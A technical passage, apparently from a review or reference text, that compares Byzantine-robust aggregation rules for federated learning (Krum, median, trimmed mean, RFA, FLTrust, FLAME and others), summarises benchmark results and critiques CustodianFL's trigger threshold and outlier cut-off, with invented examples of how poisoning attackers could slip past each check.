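Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the maximum number that may be hostile. Each update is scored against its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. Up to $f$ of these may be hostile, so at least $n-2f-2$ are honest. The proof uses the honest neighbours to relate the chosen update to the true gradient, and its bound divides by their minimum number. With ten clients, that minimum is six when $f=1$ and two when $f=3$. When $f=4$ it is zero, so the bound is undefined.

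In an invented example of what can go wrong, six honest clients send values very close to 0 but not identical, and four attackers work together.

If the operator sets $f=5$, each score counts only three neighbours. All four attackers submit 1,000, so each has three identical neighbours and a score of zero. Krum therefore picks 1,000, and it would pick any other number that all four submitted. With $f=4$, each score counts four neighbours, so the score of an attacker at 1,000 has to include one honest client, which raises it to about a million. The attackers now have to stay close to an honest client, but they can choose the most unusual one, such as a children's hospital.

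Setting $f$ too low causes a different failure. With $f=1$, each score counts seven neighbours, but an honest client has only five honest peers, so its score must include two attackers. Suppose three attackers submit 100 as decoys and the fourth submits 10. An honest client scores about 10² + 100² = 10,100, while the fourth attacker scores 6 × 10² + 90² = 8,700 and wins with the lower score. Moving the decoys farther out lets the fourth attacker submit a larger value and still win.

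The exact condition depends partly on how Krum counts neighbours. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) changes Krum to discard the $f$ farthest updates instead of $f+1$, and proves a bound that needs only $n>2f$. Bareilles and colleagues show that no rule can tolerate more attackers than this. Some rules need a larger honest majority than Krum. Bulyan, for example, which selects updates with Krum and then averages the values nearest the median, requires $n \geq 4f+3$, so with ten clients it tolerates only one attacker.

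CustodianFL uses multi-Krum to estimate a reference model in the first round. Its version for adaptive attackers does this in every round. Han and colleagues set multi-Krum's $f$ to half the clients, which violates Krum's condition. With ten clients, four identical malicious models would get the best scores and make up four of the five models in the reference.

### Medians and trimmed means

Coordinate-wise rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value the clients sent for that parameter. The trimmed mean sorts the values, removes a share $\beta$ from each end and averages what remains:

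$$\mathrm{TM}(g_1,\dots,g_n)[k] = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{i \in U_k} g_i[k]$$

Here $U_k$ is the set of clients whose values for parameter $k$ remain after trimming. The median can be used without knowing the number of attackers, as long as a majority of clients are honest. For the trimmed mean, $\beta$ must be at least the share of attackers, or some of the attackers' values may remain.

For the ten hospitals, the median is 0. The trimmed mean is 0.38 if it removes one value from each end and 0 if it removes four. Trimming more values protects against more attackers but also discards more of the honest minority's contribution.

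*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proved error limits for both rules, with weaker assumptions for the median. The proofs still require the honest gradients to be well behaved, for example not too skewed in any one parameter. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that if only the gradients' overall spread is limited, the error of both rules can exceed the best achievable by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that square root is 1,000.

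Robust Federated Aggregation, or RFA, takes a median of whole models instead. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) defines this geometric median as the point $v$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \lVert v - w_i \rVert$$

where $w_i$ is a local model and $\alpha_i$ its weight. The distances are not squared, so a remote model has less pull than it has on an average. The server approximates the solution by repeated weighted averaging. In each pass, it multiplies a model's weight by one over its distance from the current estimate, so a model ten times as far away counts a tenth as much. *FedSECA* (2024) uses three passes.

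RFA doesn't need to know the number of attackers, but honest clients must hold most of the total weight. If the weights are proportional to the number of examples each client reports, a client that inflates its share to 0.91, as client A could in the first example, makes its own model the geometric median. For a single parameter with equal weights, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so RFA would also return 0 for the ten hospitals.

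### Rules based on length and direction

Norm clipping shortens any update that exceeds a chosen length $M$:

$$\Delta_i' = \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_i \rVert / M)}$$

The server then averages as usual. In the earlier model replacement example, the attacker's update was (3.0, −2.0), with a length of 3.6. If $M$ is 0.5, clipping reduces it to about (0.42, −0.28), and averaging over ten clients means it moves the global model by (0.04, −0.03) instead of (0.3, −0.2). Clipping leaves any update shorter than $M$ unchanged, including malicious ones. The operator needs only a good estimate of how long honest updates are at that stage of training, not the number of attackers.

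FoolsGold targets attackers who control several clients and make them pursue the same goal. It adds up each client's updates over all rounds, $h_i$, and compares these histories using the parameters that matter most to the model's output. In simplified form, a client's weight is

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

The full rule also rescales the weights and includes a correction to protect honest clients that resemble an attacker. FoolsGold assumes that honest clients have different data, since clients with similar data would look like accomplices. It can miss a lone attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. The server also has to store the histories, which takes a lot of memory for a large language model.

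FLTrust requires a small clean dataset at the server. The server trains on it to get its own update $g_0$, and gives each client a trust score

$$S_i = \max(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0))$$

It rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$ and averages the results, weighted by trust score. This does not require an honest majority, but the server's data must represent the clients' data. If the server's update in the three-client example were (0.1, 0.1), client C would get a trust score of 1, while the honest clients A and B would each get 0.32. A consortium formed because its members cannot share records may also struggle to assemble a representative clean dataset.

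FLAME clusters the updates by direction and treats those with small angles between them as honest. It clips these to the median length of all updates, averages them and adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. It does not require the number of attackers in advance, but it assumes that most clients are honest and that their updates point in similar directions. The noise affects the model in every round, even when there is no attacker.

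### Predicting a client from its own past

FLDetector, a defence from 2022, checks whether clients behave consistently over time. From a client's previous update and the latest change in the global model, it predicts the next update:

$$\hat{g}_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat{H}^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat{H}^t$ is an estimate, based on earlier rounds, of how gradients change as the model changes. A client's suspicion score is the distance between its predicted and actual updates, averaged over recent rounds. The server removes a group of clients only if the scores separate into distinct groups, so it may remove nobody when there is no attack.

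This suits hospitals better than phones. The server has no history to use in the first rounds. A client that trains normally on mislabelled data may also be predictable.

### What the benchmarks measured

Han, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *FedSecurity*, tested how defences affect accuracy when all clients are honest. They trained ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and uneven data, and compared plain averaging with multi-Krum ($m=5$), FoolsGold and RFA. They concluded that defences can reduce accuracy, and that RFA reduced it significantly. They plotted the results as curves and did not state how much accuracy was lost.

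The paper then calls nearly all existing defences impractical because they reduce accuracy when there is no attack. That is a broad conclusion to draw from three defences tested on one dataset. Some of the same people worked on CustodianFL, which the paper presents as a response to its findings. Multi-Krum was also set to discard more models than necessary. It kept five models but could have kept nine, because only one client in ten was malicious in the benchmark's default attacks.

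Other FedSecurity experiments suggest that discarding models sometimes lowers accuracy only slightly. With 100 clients, a tenth of them sending random parameters, multi-Krum kept only five models per round and still came very close to the accuracy of training without an attack. It also came close with ten clients and evenly distributed data. But multi-Krum failed on Shakespeare, a text-prediction dataset, and FoolsGold failed on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Han and colleagues suggest that the two rules excluded or down-weighted models that mattered early in training.

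FLPoison, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, covers 2,040 settings. Without an attack and with one training step per round, accuracy averaged over the defences was 96.9% on MNIST when data was spread evenly across clients and 93.7% when it was not. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 74.7% and 63.0%. These averages do not show how much each defence reduces accuracy.

The closest substitute is each defence's accuracy under data-poisoning attacks, most of which are designed to leave accuracy intact. The table shows accuracy (%) with even data, then with uneven data. "Longer" means clients trained for several passes between rounds, as they usually do in practice.

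| Rule | MNIST, one step | MNIST, longer | CIFAR-10, one step | CIFAR-10, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.2 → 94.7 | 85.0 → 83.6 | 65.9 → 55.0 | 66.5 → 69.5 |
| Krum | 94.5 → 75.7 | 96.8 → 86.7 | 72.6 → 44.6 | 75.0 → 55.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 96.4 → 81.6 | 98.1 → 94.8 | 73.7 → 52.0 | 74.4 → 71.9 |
| Median | 95.4 → 74.9 | 98.1 → 92.1 | 75.1 → 69.5 | 76.1 → 74.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.8 → 93.2 | 84.9 → 83.1 | 66.1 → 61.1 | 76.2 → 75.9 |
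| RFA | 95.3 → 93.3 | 97.9 → 92.5 | 74.9 → 75.8 | 76.2 → 75.0 |
| Norm clipping | 95.5 → 95.0 | 85.3 → 90.3 | 71.0 → 74.7 | 67.4 → 70.1 |
| FoolsGold | 69.6 → 62.4 | 42.6 → 24.8 | – | – |
| FLTrust | 97.4 → 89.5 | 97.9 → 91.9 | 75.2 → 65.9 | 72.5 → 71.5 |
| FLAME | 97.0 → 88.5 | 98.8 → 96.8 | 74.6 → 51.6 | 76.0 → 68.9 |

Several defences beat the plain average because some of the attacks lowered accuracy. The first column is probably the closest to attack-free training, because the plain average there stayed within two points of the attack-free figures. Every rule in that column except FoolsGold reached at least 94% with even data. With uneven data, Krum and the median fell by about 20 points, while trimmed mean, RFA and norm clipping lost two points or less.

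RFA was among the most stable rules in FLPoison, which contradicts the impression from FedSecurity, although both benchmarks used uneven CIFAR-10 data. The number of clients and implementation details may explain the difference, but neither benchmark isolates the cause. FoolsGold did badly even with uneven data, which it was designed for, and crashed on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to settings that do not transfer between datasets.

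The rules that barely reduced accuracy when nobody attacked gave little protection against backdoors and label flipping. On CIFAR-10, these attacks had an average success rate of 58% under plain averaging, 62% under trimmed mean, 55% under norm clipping and 52% under RFA. Krum and multi-Krum reduced it to 9%, and FLAME to 18%. The ranking was different for untargeted attacks. On MNIST, average accuracy under those attacks was 62% with plain averaging, 58% with Krum, 73% with the median and 92% with FLTrust. FLTrust had an advantage in this test because its clean data came from the same distribution as the clients' data.

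Defences also differ in how much computing time they need at the server. In a small test on MNIST, Krum, multi-Krum, the median and RFA took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, and FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long.

### The comparison table of Han and colleagues

Han and colleagues compare CustodianFL with twelve other defences on eight criteria, six of which are in the table below. The other two are whether clients can verify that the server ran the defence, which only CustodianFL allows, and whether the defence avoids reweighting clients. Bucketing averages submissions in random groups before applying another rule. Flip, Snowball, DeepSight and BayBFed defend against backdoors.

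| Defence | Detects whether there is an attack | Removes malicious models | Needs no impractical knowledge | Leaves aggregation unchanged | Spares honest models | Performs well without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| RFA | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| FoolsGold | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Norm clipping | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
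| Bucketing | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Median | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Trimmed mean | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Flip | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Snowball | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| FLAME | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepSight | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| BayBFed | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CustodianFL | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

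Several entries in the table are doubtful. It lists trimmed mean as needing no impractical knowledge, but someone has to choose what share to trim. Kasyap and colleagues list a known upper bound on the number of attackers as an input to both trimmed mean and Krum. Bucketing has the same problem because it applies Krum to the groups by default.

The entries for median and trimmed mean are also hard to reconcile. Both methods replace the average with a calculation on each parameter's sorted values, but only the median is classed as changing the aggregation. Only the median is classed as leaving honest models unharmed, although it ignores more honest values than trimmed mean does. FLAME is not classed as removing malicious models, even though it excludes updates outside its main cluster. RFA is classed as free from reweighting, although the server computes it by reweighting models according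 to distance.

The table's row for CustodianFL is too favourable, because the defence needs a similarity threshold and an outlier cut-off that both depend on the data. The table also leaves out FLTrust, the strongest defence against untargeted attacks in FLPoison, and FLDetector, which, like CustodianFL, uses past behaviour and removes clients only when it finds signs of an attack.

### How far the complaint holds

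The complaint that existing defences are impractical is partly about the prior knowledge they need. This objection is fair for Krum, multi-Krum and trimmed mean, which need an estimate of the number of attackers, and for FLTrust, which needs clean data. It is weaker for the median and RFA, which need only an honest majority. CustodianFL also assumes that at least half the clients are honest.

The other objection is lost accuracy, which depends on the data. When clients have similar image data, most simple rules lose little. With uneven data, trimmed mean and RFA still did well in most of the FLPoison settings, but Krum did badly in all of them. Kasyap and colleagues report about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for Krum, trimmed mean and FLTrust when nobody attacked. This suggests that the three lose about the same amount of accuracy in that setup, but the size of the loss is unclear without a figure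 for plain averaging. There is less evidence for text, and multi-Krum's failure on the Shakespeare dataset is a reason for caution. Raj P V and colleagues also warn that studies differ so much in datasets, data splits and attacks that their results are hard to compare.

A consortium worried mainly about sabotage might reasonably run RFA or the median in every round. The choice is harder for a consortium worried about backdoors, because the rules that stopped backdoors best in FLPoison were also among those that lost the most accuracy on uneven data. Switching on such a rule only when needed is most attractive for this second consortium.

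The last column below is based on evidence from both benchmarks and on how each rule works. The FLPoison accuracy figures used there come from runs with data poisoning.

| Defence | What it must know or assume | Likely cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | number of attackers, with $2f+2<n$; similar client data | discards all but one model; about 10 to 28 points lower with uneven than with even data |
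| Multi-Krum | as for Krum, and how many models to keep | small with even data; about 3 to 22 points lower with uneven data |
| Median | honest majority; similar client data | small with even data; about 2 to 21 points lower with uneven data |
| Trimmed mean | share of values to trim, at least the share of attackers | small in most settings; grows with the share trimmed |
| RFA | honest clients hold most of the weight | significant in FedSecurity, small in FLPoison |
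| Norm clipping | usual length of honest updates | small if the limit is high enough |
| FoolsGold | earlier rounds; honest clients differ and attackers act alike | some loss in FedSecurity; probably high when clients have similar data |
| FLTrust | clean, representative data at the server | small with even data; about 1 to 9 points lower with uneven data |
| FLAME | honest majority with updates in similar directions | added noise; about 2 to 23 points lower with uneven data |
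| FLDetector | several earlier rounds from the same clients | not measured in either benchmark; none in rounds where it removes nobody |

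## Setting the trigger: the check that decides whether to look for attackers

A consortium that wants to use a strict defence only when it is needed must decide in each round whether to apply it. In CustodianFL, the server makes this decision with a trigger check, which it runs after all the local models have arrived and before it averages any of them.

### The check, line by line

Han and colleagues set the check out as a six-line algorithm. Its inputs are the round number, the local models of that round, and a similarity threshold $\gamma$ between −1 and 1. The measure of similarity between a local model $w_i$ and a reference model $w_r$ is the cosine:

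$$S_c(w_i, w_r) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_r}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_r\rVert}$$

The server then proceeds as follows:

1. In round 0, return "true". The removal step runs whatever the clients have sent.
2. In any later round, load the clients' cached models and the global model from the round before.
3. Take the clients one at a time. Compare each new local model with the global model, and then with the same client's cached model.
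4. If either similarity is below $\gamma$, return "true" and stop.
5. If no client has a low score, return "false". The server averages all the models as usual.

Han and colleagues always run the removal step in round 0 because no earlier round has produced a global model. The server could compare the first submissions with the initial model it broadcast, but an untrained model makes a poor reference.

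The cache holds models that Han and colleagues call "verified benign", which means only that the server did not remove them in an earlier round. If the server missed a poisoned model, it can therefore end up judging the same client's next submission against that model.

One low score triggers the removal step, so comparing a client's model with its own earlier models can add alarms but can't cancel them. A children's hospital whose model is far from the global model will trigger the removal step even if it has sent nearly the same model every time.

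The check also stops at the first low score, so it produces a yes or no rather than a list of suspects. The paper's abstract says the second stage "further examines these candidates", but in the algorithms the removal step scores every client. A client that passed both comparisons, whether honest or malicious, can therefore still be removed from the round because another client's model triggered that step.

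The algorithm has no rule for an all-zero model, whose cosine similarity is undefined. In standard computer arithmetic the result is "not a number", which does not count as less than $\gamma$, so the model would pass the check in a literal implementation. Some libraries return 0 instead, which triggers the removal step at any positive $\gamma$.

All this assumes that every client takes part in every round. For clients that skip rounds, Han and colleagues suggest keeping the last cached model and using the global model instead when the cached one is too old, but they don't specify how old that is. A client that takes part only once is also compared with the global model. Among phones, the check is therefore essentially a comparison with the global model.

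### How large an update has to be

The following calculation is this reference's own, with invented numbers. Let $w$ be the global model and $u$ a client's update, and suppose the two are perpendicular, as unrelated directions in a large model very nearly are. By Pythagoras, the similarity between the global model and the client's local model $w+u$ is

$$S_c(w, w+u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

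If the global model has norm (length) 10 and an honest update has norm 1, the similarity is 0.995. An update ten times as large, as in model replacement with ten equal clients, lowers it to 0.71, which still passes at $\gamma = 0.5$. The similarity falls below 0.5 only if the update's norm exceeds 17.3.

| Threshold $\gamma$ | Update norm that triggers the removal step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 17.3 |
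| 0.6 | above 13.3 |
| 0.7 | above 10.2 |
| 0.8 | above 7.5 |
| 0.9 | above 4.8 |
| 0.99 | above 1.4 |

Comparing with the client's own earlier model hardly changes this. If the client's previous update also had norm 1 in yet another perpendicular direction, and the global model has barely moved since, the limit at $\gamma = 0.5$ drops from 17.3 to 17.2.

An update that points against the global model lowers the similarity faster than a perpendicular one. An update that points in the same direction as the global model does not lower it at all, because cosine similarity ignores length. For example, if nine of ten equally weighted clients return $w$ and the tenth returns $11w$, the average is $2w$, and the tenth client's similarity to the global model is exactly 1.

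A check on updates alone would not have these blind spots, but it would raise more false alarms. Where honest updates are nearly perpendicular, their similarities are close to 0, so a threshold of 0.5 would trigger the removal step in almost every round. Comparing whole models avoids this by keeping honest scores close to 1, but the shared starting point also hides most of what an attacker adds. A limit on update length, set at three times the usual norm, would catch the tenfold update that passes at $\gamma = 0.5$, but not an attacker who scales to just below the limit.

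### One layer in place of the whole model

The server compares only one layer of each model, the second to last, which Han and colleagues call the importance layer. They want a layer that captures a good deal of the model for its size and works across datasets and architectures. It should be more informative than most layers but doesn't have to be the most informative.

To test the choice, they measured the norm of each layer in the local models of a convolutional network, a recurrent text network and ResNet-56. The second-to-last layer had a larger norm than most other layers. They call this "sensitivity" and conclude that the layer can represent the model.

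That conclusion does not follow well for a cosine check. The score depends on the length of the update relative to the length of the weights, so a given change moves the score less in a layer with longer weights. In an earlier version of the paper, Han and colleagues ranked the layers by the norm of their gradients. This seems the better criterion, because it picks out the layers that training changes most.

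In the convolutional network, the layer has 7,936 of the model's 1,199,882 parameters, or 0.7%. Using only this layer mainly helps the zero-knowledge proof, which takes more work with every number in the computation. It matters less for storage, since a server could easily cache ten complete models of this size in about 48 megabytes.

It is unclear which layer this is. Han and colleagues use this network with the FEMNIST dataset, which has 62 classes, and 7,936 is 62 × 128. That would fit the weights connecting a hidden layer of 128 units to the output, which belong to the last layer, not the second-to-last. Software often stores a layer's weights and offsets as separate entries, which would make the output weights the second-to-last entry in the list. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but anyone reimplementing the check should first confirm which layer is meant, because an attacker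 who trains on wrong labels changes the output weights directly.

Measuring one layer can give quite a different result from measuring the whole model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the layer has norm 2. If an honest update has norm 0.4 within it, multiplying that update by ten lowers the similarity from 0.98 to 0.45, which is below the threshold $\gamma = 0.5$, so the removal step runs. If the honest update has norm 0.1 within the layer, the tenfold version still scores 0.89 and passes. An attacker who knows which layer the server measures can also leave that layer unchanged, train the backdoor into the others, and get a perfect score against the global model. The variant of CustodianFL for adaptive attackers measures all the parameters instead.

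### What the threshold experiment measured

Han and colleagues tested $\gamma$ at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on the same three kinds of network, with ten clients, four of them malicious. The attackers either sent random weights or attempted model replacement. With random weights the success rate was close to 100%, as expected, because a random model is almost perpendicular to the global one and scores near 0. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the success rate was at least 93% in every case, which they judge satisfactory.

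The later version of the paper reports a success rate of "at least 93%" for the trigger check but does not define success rate. The figure cannot be the modified positive predictive value, the one measure the paper introduces for the check, because that value cannot exceed 0.5. The earlier version reports the same figure and defines success rate as the share of rounds in which the check is right about whether an attack is under way. In that version, each round had a 40% chance of an attack, which came from a single client. The later version has four malicious clients and does not mention any rounds without an attack.

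Whether 93% is a good score depends on which set-up produced it. If every round contained attackers, a check that always returned "true" would score 100%. If 40% of rounds did, that check would score 40%, and one that never returned "true" would score 60%. Even under the earlier definition, the figure combines two kinds of error. If 40 of 100 rounds contained attackers, seven errors could be seven missed attacks (17.5% of the attacked rounds) or seven false alarms (11.7% of the clean rounds).

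The preference for 0.5 suggests that false alarms were the main problem. For any given set of models, raising $\gamma$ can only increase the number of rounds that trigger detection, so if missed attacks were the only errors, 0.9 would do at least as well as 0.5. Because 0.5 was the lowest value tested, a lower one might have scored better still.

The result for model replacement is harder to reconcile with the whole-model calculation, in which an update enlarged tenfold passes the check at a threshold of 0.5. The measured layer may have changed more than the rest of the model. Han and colleagues also train from scratch, and early updates are probably large compared with the weights. Neither effect would help the check much in catching a backdoor planted late in training. The experiment also did not test attacks with updates of ordinary size, such as label flipping.

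### False alarms and misses

Because a single low score triggers the removal step, false alarms become more frequent as clients are added. If each honest client independently has a probability $p$ of scoring low, then $n$ honest clients trigger the step with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. We used this formula to calculate the following shares of attack-free rounds that would trigger it.

| Honest clients | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% |
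|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 26% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |

If each of 100 clients has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm in a round, the defence runs in most rounds, even though it is meant to run rarely. To limit false alarms to 1% of rounds, the rate per client would have to be about 0.01%, or one low score in 10,000 submissions. An operator could hardly measure a rate that low before the system goes live.

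The weakest assumption here is that honest clients set off alarms independently. The alarms fall in fewer rounds if these clients tend to score low together, say after an unusually large change in the global model, and in more rounds if their low scores never coincide. If the average alarm rate per client is 1%, the true share of triggered rounds lies between 1% and 10% with ten clients, and between 1% and 100% with a hundred.

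Most alarms will also be false if attacks are as rare as Han and colleagues believe. Suppose that one round in 100 contains an attack and the check catches them all. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per client, about one alarm in ten is genuine with ten clients, and about one in 64 with a hundred.

A false alarm is tolerable, though. The removal step runs for one round and may discard some honest models, as many defences do in every round. A miss is worse because the server then filters nothing, and one such round can be enough to plant a backdoor by model replacement. The poisoned average also becomes the reference for the next round. Honest clients train from it, so their scores may look normal.

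The earlier version's accuracy measure counts false alarms and missed attacks equally. A consortium worried about backdoors should probably accept more false alarms than that measure favours, and set $\gamma$ higher. It could run some rounds with clients it trusts, record the lowest score in each, and choose $\gamma$ from those scores. With 20 such rounds, setting $\gamma$ just above the lowest recorded score would have caused one false alarm.

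### One group of scores or two

A server can compare the clients' scores with one another instead of with a fixed number. Lesaignoux and colleagues measure each client's similarity to the average of the current round's submissions. In the basic version of their defence, the server rejects clients below a fixed threshold, which they set at 0.903 when timing the proofs. In another version, the threshold is the mean of the scores, so it adjusts as the clients' models become more alike. But in nearly every round some clients score below the mean, and Lesaignoux and colleagues warn that the server could exclude up to half of the honest clients in a round without an attack.

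In an appendix they give a test for whether there are two groups of clients at all. The server sorts the similarities and splits the clients at the largest gap between neighbours. It accepts the split if

$$\frac{\Delta_{\max}}{\Delta_{\text{mean}}} \ge k_1, \qquad \frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\max(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)} \ge k_2, \qquad |\mu_1-\mu_2| \ge 0.02$$

Here $\Delta_{\max}$ and $\Delta_{\text{mean}}$ are the largest and the mean gap, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in each group. The largest gap must be large compared with the mean gap, the groups must be far apart compared with their own spread, and the distance between them must be at least 1% of the range from −1 to 1. If any condition fails, the server still accepts the split if the gap ratio reaches a limit $k_3$, larger than $k_1$, and the means differ by at least 0.05. Otherwise, it keeps all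 clients in one group.

In an invented example, ten honest clients have similarities of 0.950, 0.956, 0.960, 0.962, 0.965, 0.967, 0.970, 0.973, 0.976 and 0.980. The mean is 0.966, so a threshold at the mean rejects five of them. The largest gap, 0.006, separates the first client from the rest, and the means on either side differ by only 0.018. The test therefore finds one group and keeps all ten.

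If two attackers at 0.70 and 0.72 replace the two lowest clients, the largest gap is 0.24, or 7.7 times the mean gap, and the group means differ by 0.26. The server will accept the split unless the operator has chosen very high limits. If instead the only change is that a children's hospital at 0.90 replaces the client at 0.950, the largest gap is 6.3 times the mean gap and the group means differ by 0.068. Limits low enough to catch most attacks would probably flag the hospital too.

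The exception helps only when the second condition fails, for example because a distant outlier has widened the spread of its own group. It is meant for the case where such an outlier inflates the mean gap and makes the first condition fail, but it cannot help there because a ratio below $k_1$ is also below $k_3$. The limits also need adjusting to the number of clients. With $n$ clients, the largest gap is at most $n-1$ times the mean gap, so with ten clients any $k_1$ above 9 would switch the test off.

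Unlike a fixed $\gamma$, the first two conditions adapt to each round, so the operator need not know in advance how similar honest models will be. Coordinated attackers could exploit this by spreading out their scores until no single gap is wide. The test's error rate is unknown because Lesaignoux and colleagues did not use it in their experiments.

### When to start looking

A trigger can also depend on time. FLDetector needs a history of each client, and Han and colleagues note that its published code begins detection at round 50 on MNIST and FEMNIST and at round 20 on CIFAR-10. They object that attackers may attack earlier.

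*On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning* (Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq, 2021) argues that some delay is an advantage. In the defence it tests, the server tracks the error of each client's model on a small validation dataset from round to round and removes clients that do not seem to be learning. The ten clients each had a copy of the same training data, and the malicious ones sent random numbers with a very large spread. The attackers were active throughout ("static"), behaved honestly at first ("pretence"), or switched roles at random ("randomised").

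The table shows accuracy on MNIST in round 58. For the pretence and randomised attacks, the figures with a defence come from adding up the differences that Al Mallah and colleagues report.

| Attack | No defence | Start at round 0 | Start at round 10 | Start at round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Pretence | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Randomised | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

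Starting the defence immediately was worse than having no defence under the static attack. On CIFAR-10, waiting ten rounds to start raised accuracy by 13 points under the static attack and 8 under the pretence attack, and made no difference under the randomised attack. Waiting until round 40 instead of round 10 lowered accuracy by 10 points under the static attack and 3 under the randomised attack, but raised it by 2 under the pretence attack.

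Al Mallah and colleagues say waiting helps because the defence misjudges honest clients in early rounds, when their errors have not yet settled into a pattern. Their measurements only partly support this. When the defence started at round 0 on MNIST, its precision was higher than its recall in almost every round, so it missed attackers more often than it wrongly removed honest clients. When it started at round 10, the reverse was true.

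These results come from a defence that tracks each client's progress, so they do not apply directly to one that compares weights. But they cast some doubt on CustodianFL's automatic activation in round 0, when honest models are least settled and the removal step has only an estimated reference. Delaying activation is easier to justify for backdoors than for sabotage, because backdoors planted very early tend to fade.

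CustodianFL has no starting round to choose after that, but its fixed threshold suits some stages of training better than others. Honest updates usually shrink as a model converges, while the largest update that passes the check stays proportional to the norm of the global model. In the example where that norm is 10, an attacker at $\gamma = 0.5$ can send an update 17 times as long as an honest one when honest updates have norm 1, and 173 times as long when they have shrunk to 0.1. Attackers can therefore exceed honest updates by the largest factor late in training, when backdoors last longest.

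## Deciding which clients to remove: the cut-off on distance from the reference model

When CustodianFL's trigger check returns "true", the server knows only that at least one client looks unusual. It then uses each client model's distance from a reference model to decide which clients to remove. Han and colleagues call this distance the client's "evilness level".

### A filter on the length of updates

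From the second round on, the reference is the previous global model, $w_g$. The server works through four steps:

1. It computes each client's straight-line (L2) distance from the reference, $\ell_i = \lVert w_i - w_g\rVert_2$.
2. It computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances over all clients, including any attackers.
3. It removes every client with $\ell_i > \mu + \lambda\sigma$, where the operator chooses $\lambda$.
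4. It averages the remaining models and stores them for the next round's trigger check.

A removed client can submit again in the next round.

All clients start training from $w_g$, so $\ell_i$ is the length of the client's update and does not depend on its direction. Client A in the three-client example scores 0.22 whether it sends its honest update, (0.2, −0.1), or the sign-flipped one, (−0.2, 0.1). Label flipping and the attacks that stay inside the spread of honest updates also produce updates of roughly ordinary length.

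Model replacement requires the attacker to enlarge its update, and an update ten times as long as the others should stand out clearly at this step. But the server runs this step only after the trigger check fires, and in the earlier whole-model calculation a tenfold update did not set off that check at $\gamma = 0.5$. The server may therefore never run the step that is best at catching model replacement.

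The cut-off is only an upper limit, so the server never removes a client for being too close to the reference model. A client that skips training and returns the global model unchanged gets a distance of zero. Han and colleagues list clients that submit models without training among the adversaries they want to stop, but this step cannot remove those that return the global model. It is more likely to remove a hospital that trains for many steps per round, because more training usually produces a larger update.

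### What the theorem covers

Han and colleagues prove a limit on how often the step removes an honest client by mistake. If the distances follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that an honest client exceeds the cut-off is at most

$$\frac{\exp(-\lambda^2/2)}{\lambda\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

This is a standard limit for normal distributions, and it shrinks quickly as $\lambda$ grows. However, the argument that the distances are normally distributed is doubtful.

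The proof begins with the difference between a client's model and the average of the current models, although the algorithm measures distance from the previous global model. It then cites the central limit theorem to treat this difference as normally distributed because the model has many parameters. But that theorem is about sums of many random quantities, and having many parameters does not make each of them normally distributed.

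Next, the proof treats the squared distance as a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom per parameter, which holds only if the parameters vary independently and by the same amount. For the 7,936 parameters of the importance layer in the convolutional network, this implies a mean distance of about 89.1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, both measured in standard deviations of a single parameter. About 95% of honest clients would then lie within 1.6% of the mean distance, and a client 10% above the mean would be more than 12 standard deviations out. Hospitals with different patients and different amounts of data are unlikely to have distances that similar.

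The distances could still look roughly normal for other reasons. Han and colleagues suggest that random noise in training and the summing of many parameters smooth out irregularities. They also argue that the approximation is good with at least 30 clients, although their default experiments use ten. But adding clients only makes the shape of the distribution easier to see and does not make it normal.

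A larger problem is that the server computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from every client's distance, so when attackers are present, these values no longer describe the honest clients. The theorem also covers only mistaken removals, so it does not guarantee that the step will catch an attacker.

### Why a "3σ rule" runs at half a σ

Han and colleagues call their cut-off the 3σ rule because 99.7% of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean. They tested $\lambda$ at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and made 0.5 the default because it worked best.

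In the experiment, 40% of the clients were malicious in each of 100 rounds, which makes 400 malicious submissions. With the default ten clients, there were also 600 honest ones. The datasets were FEMNIST, Shakespeare and CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Han and colleagues judged each $\lambda$ by a modified positive predictive value:

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{N_{TP}}{N_{TP} + N_{FP} + N_{bad}}$$

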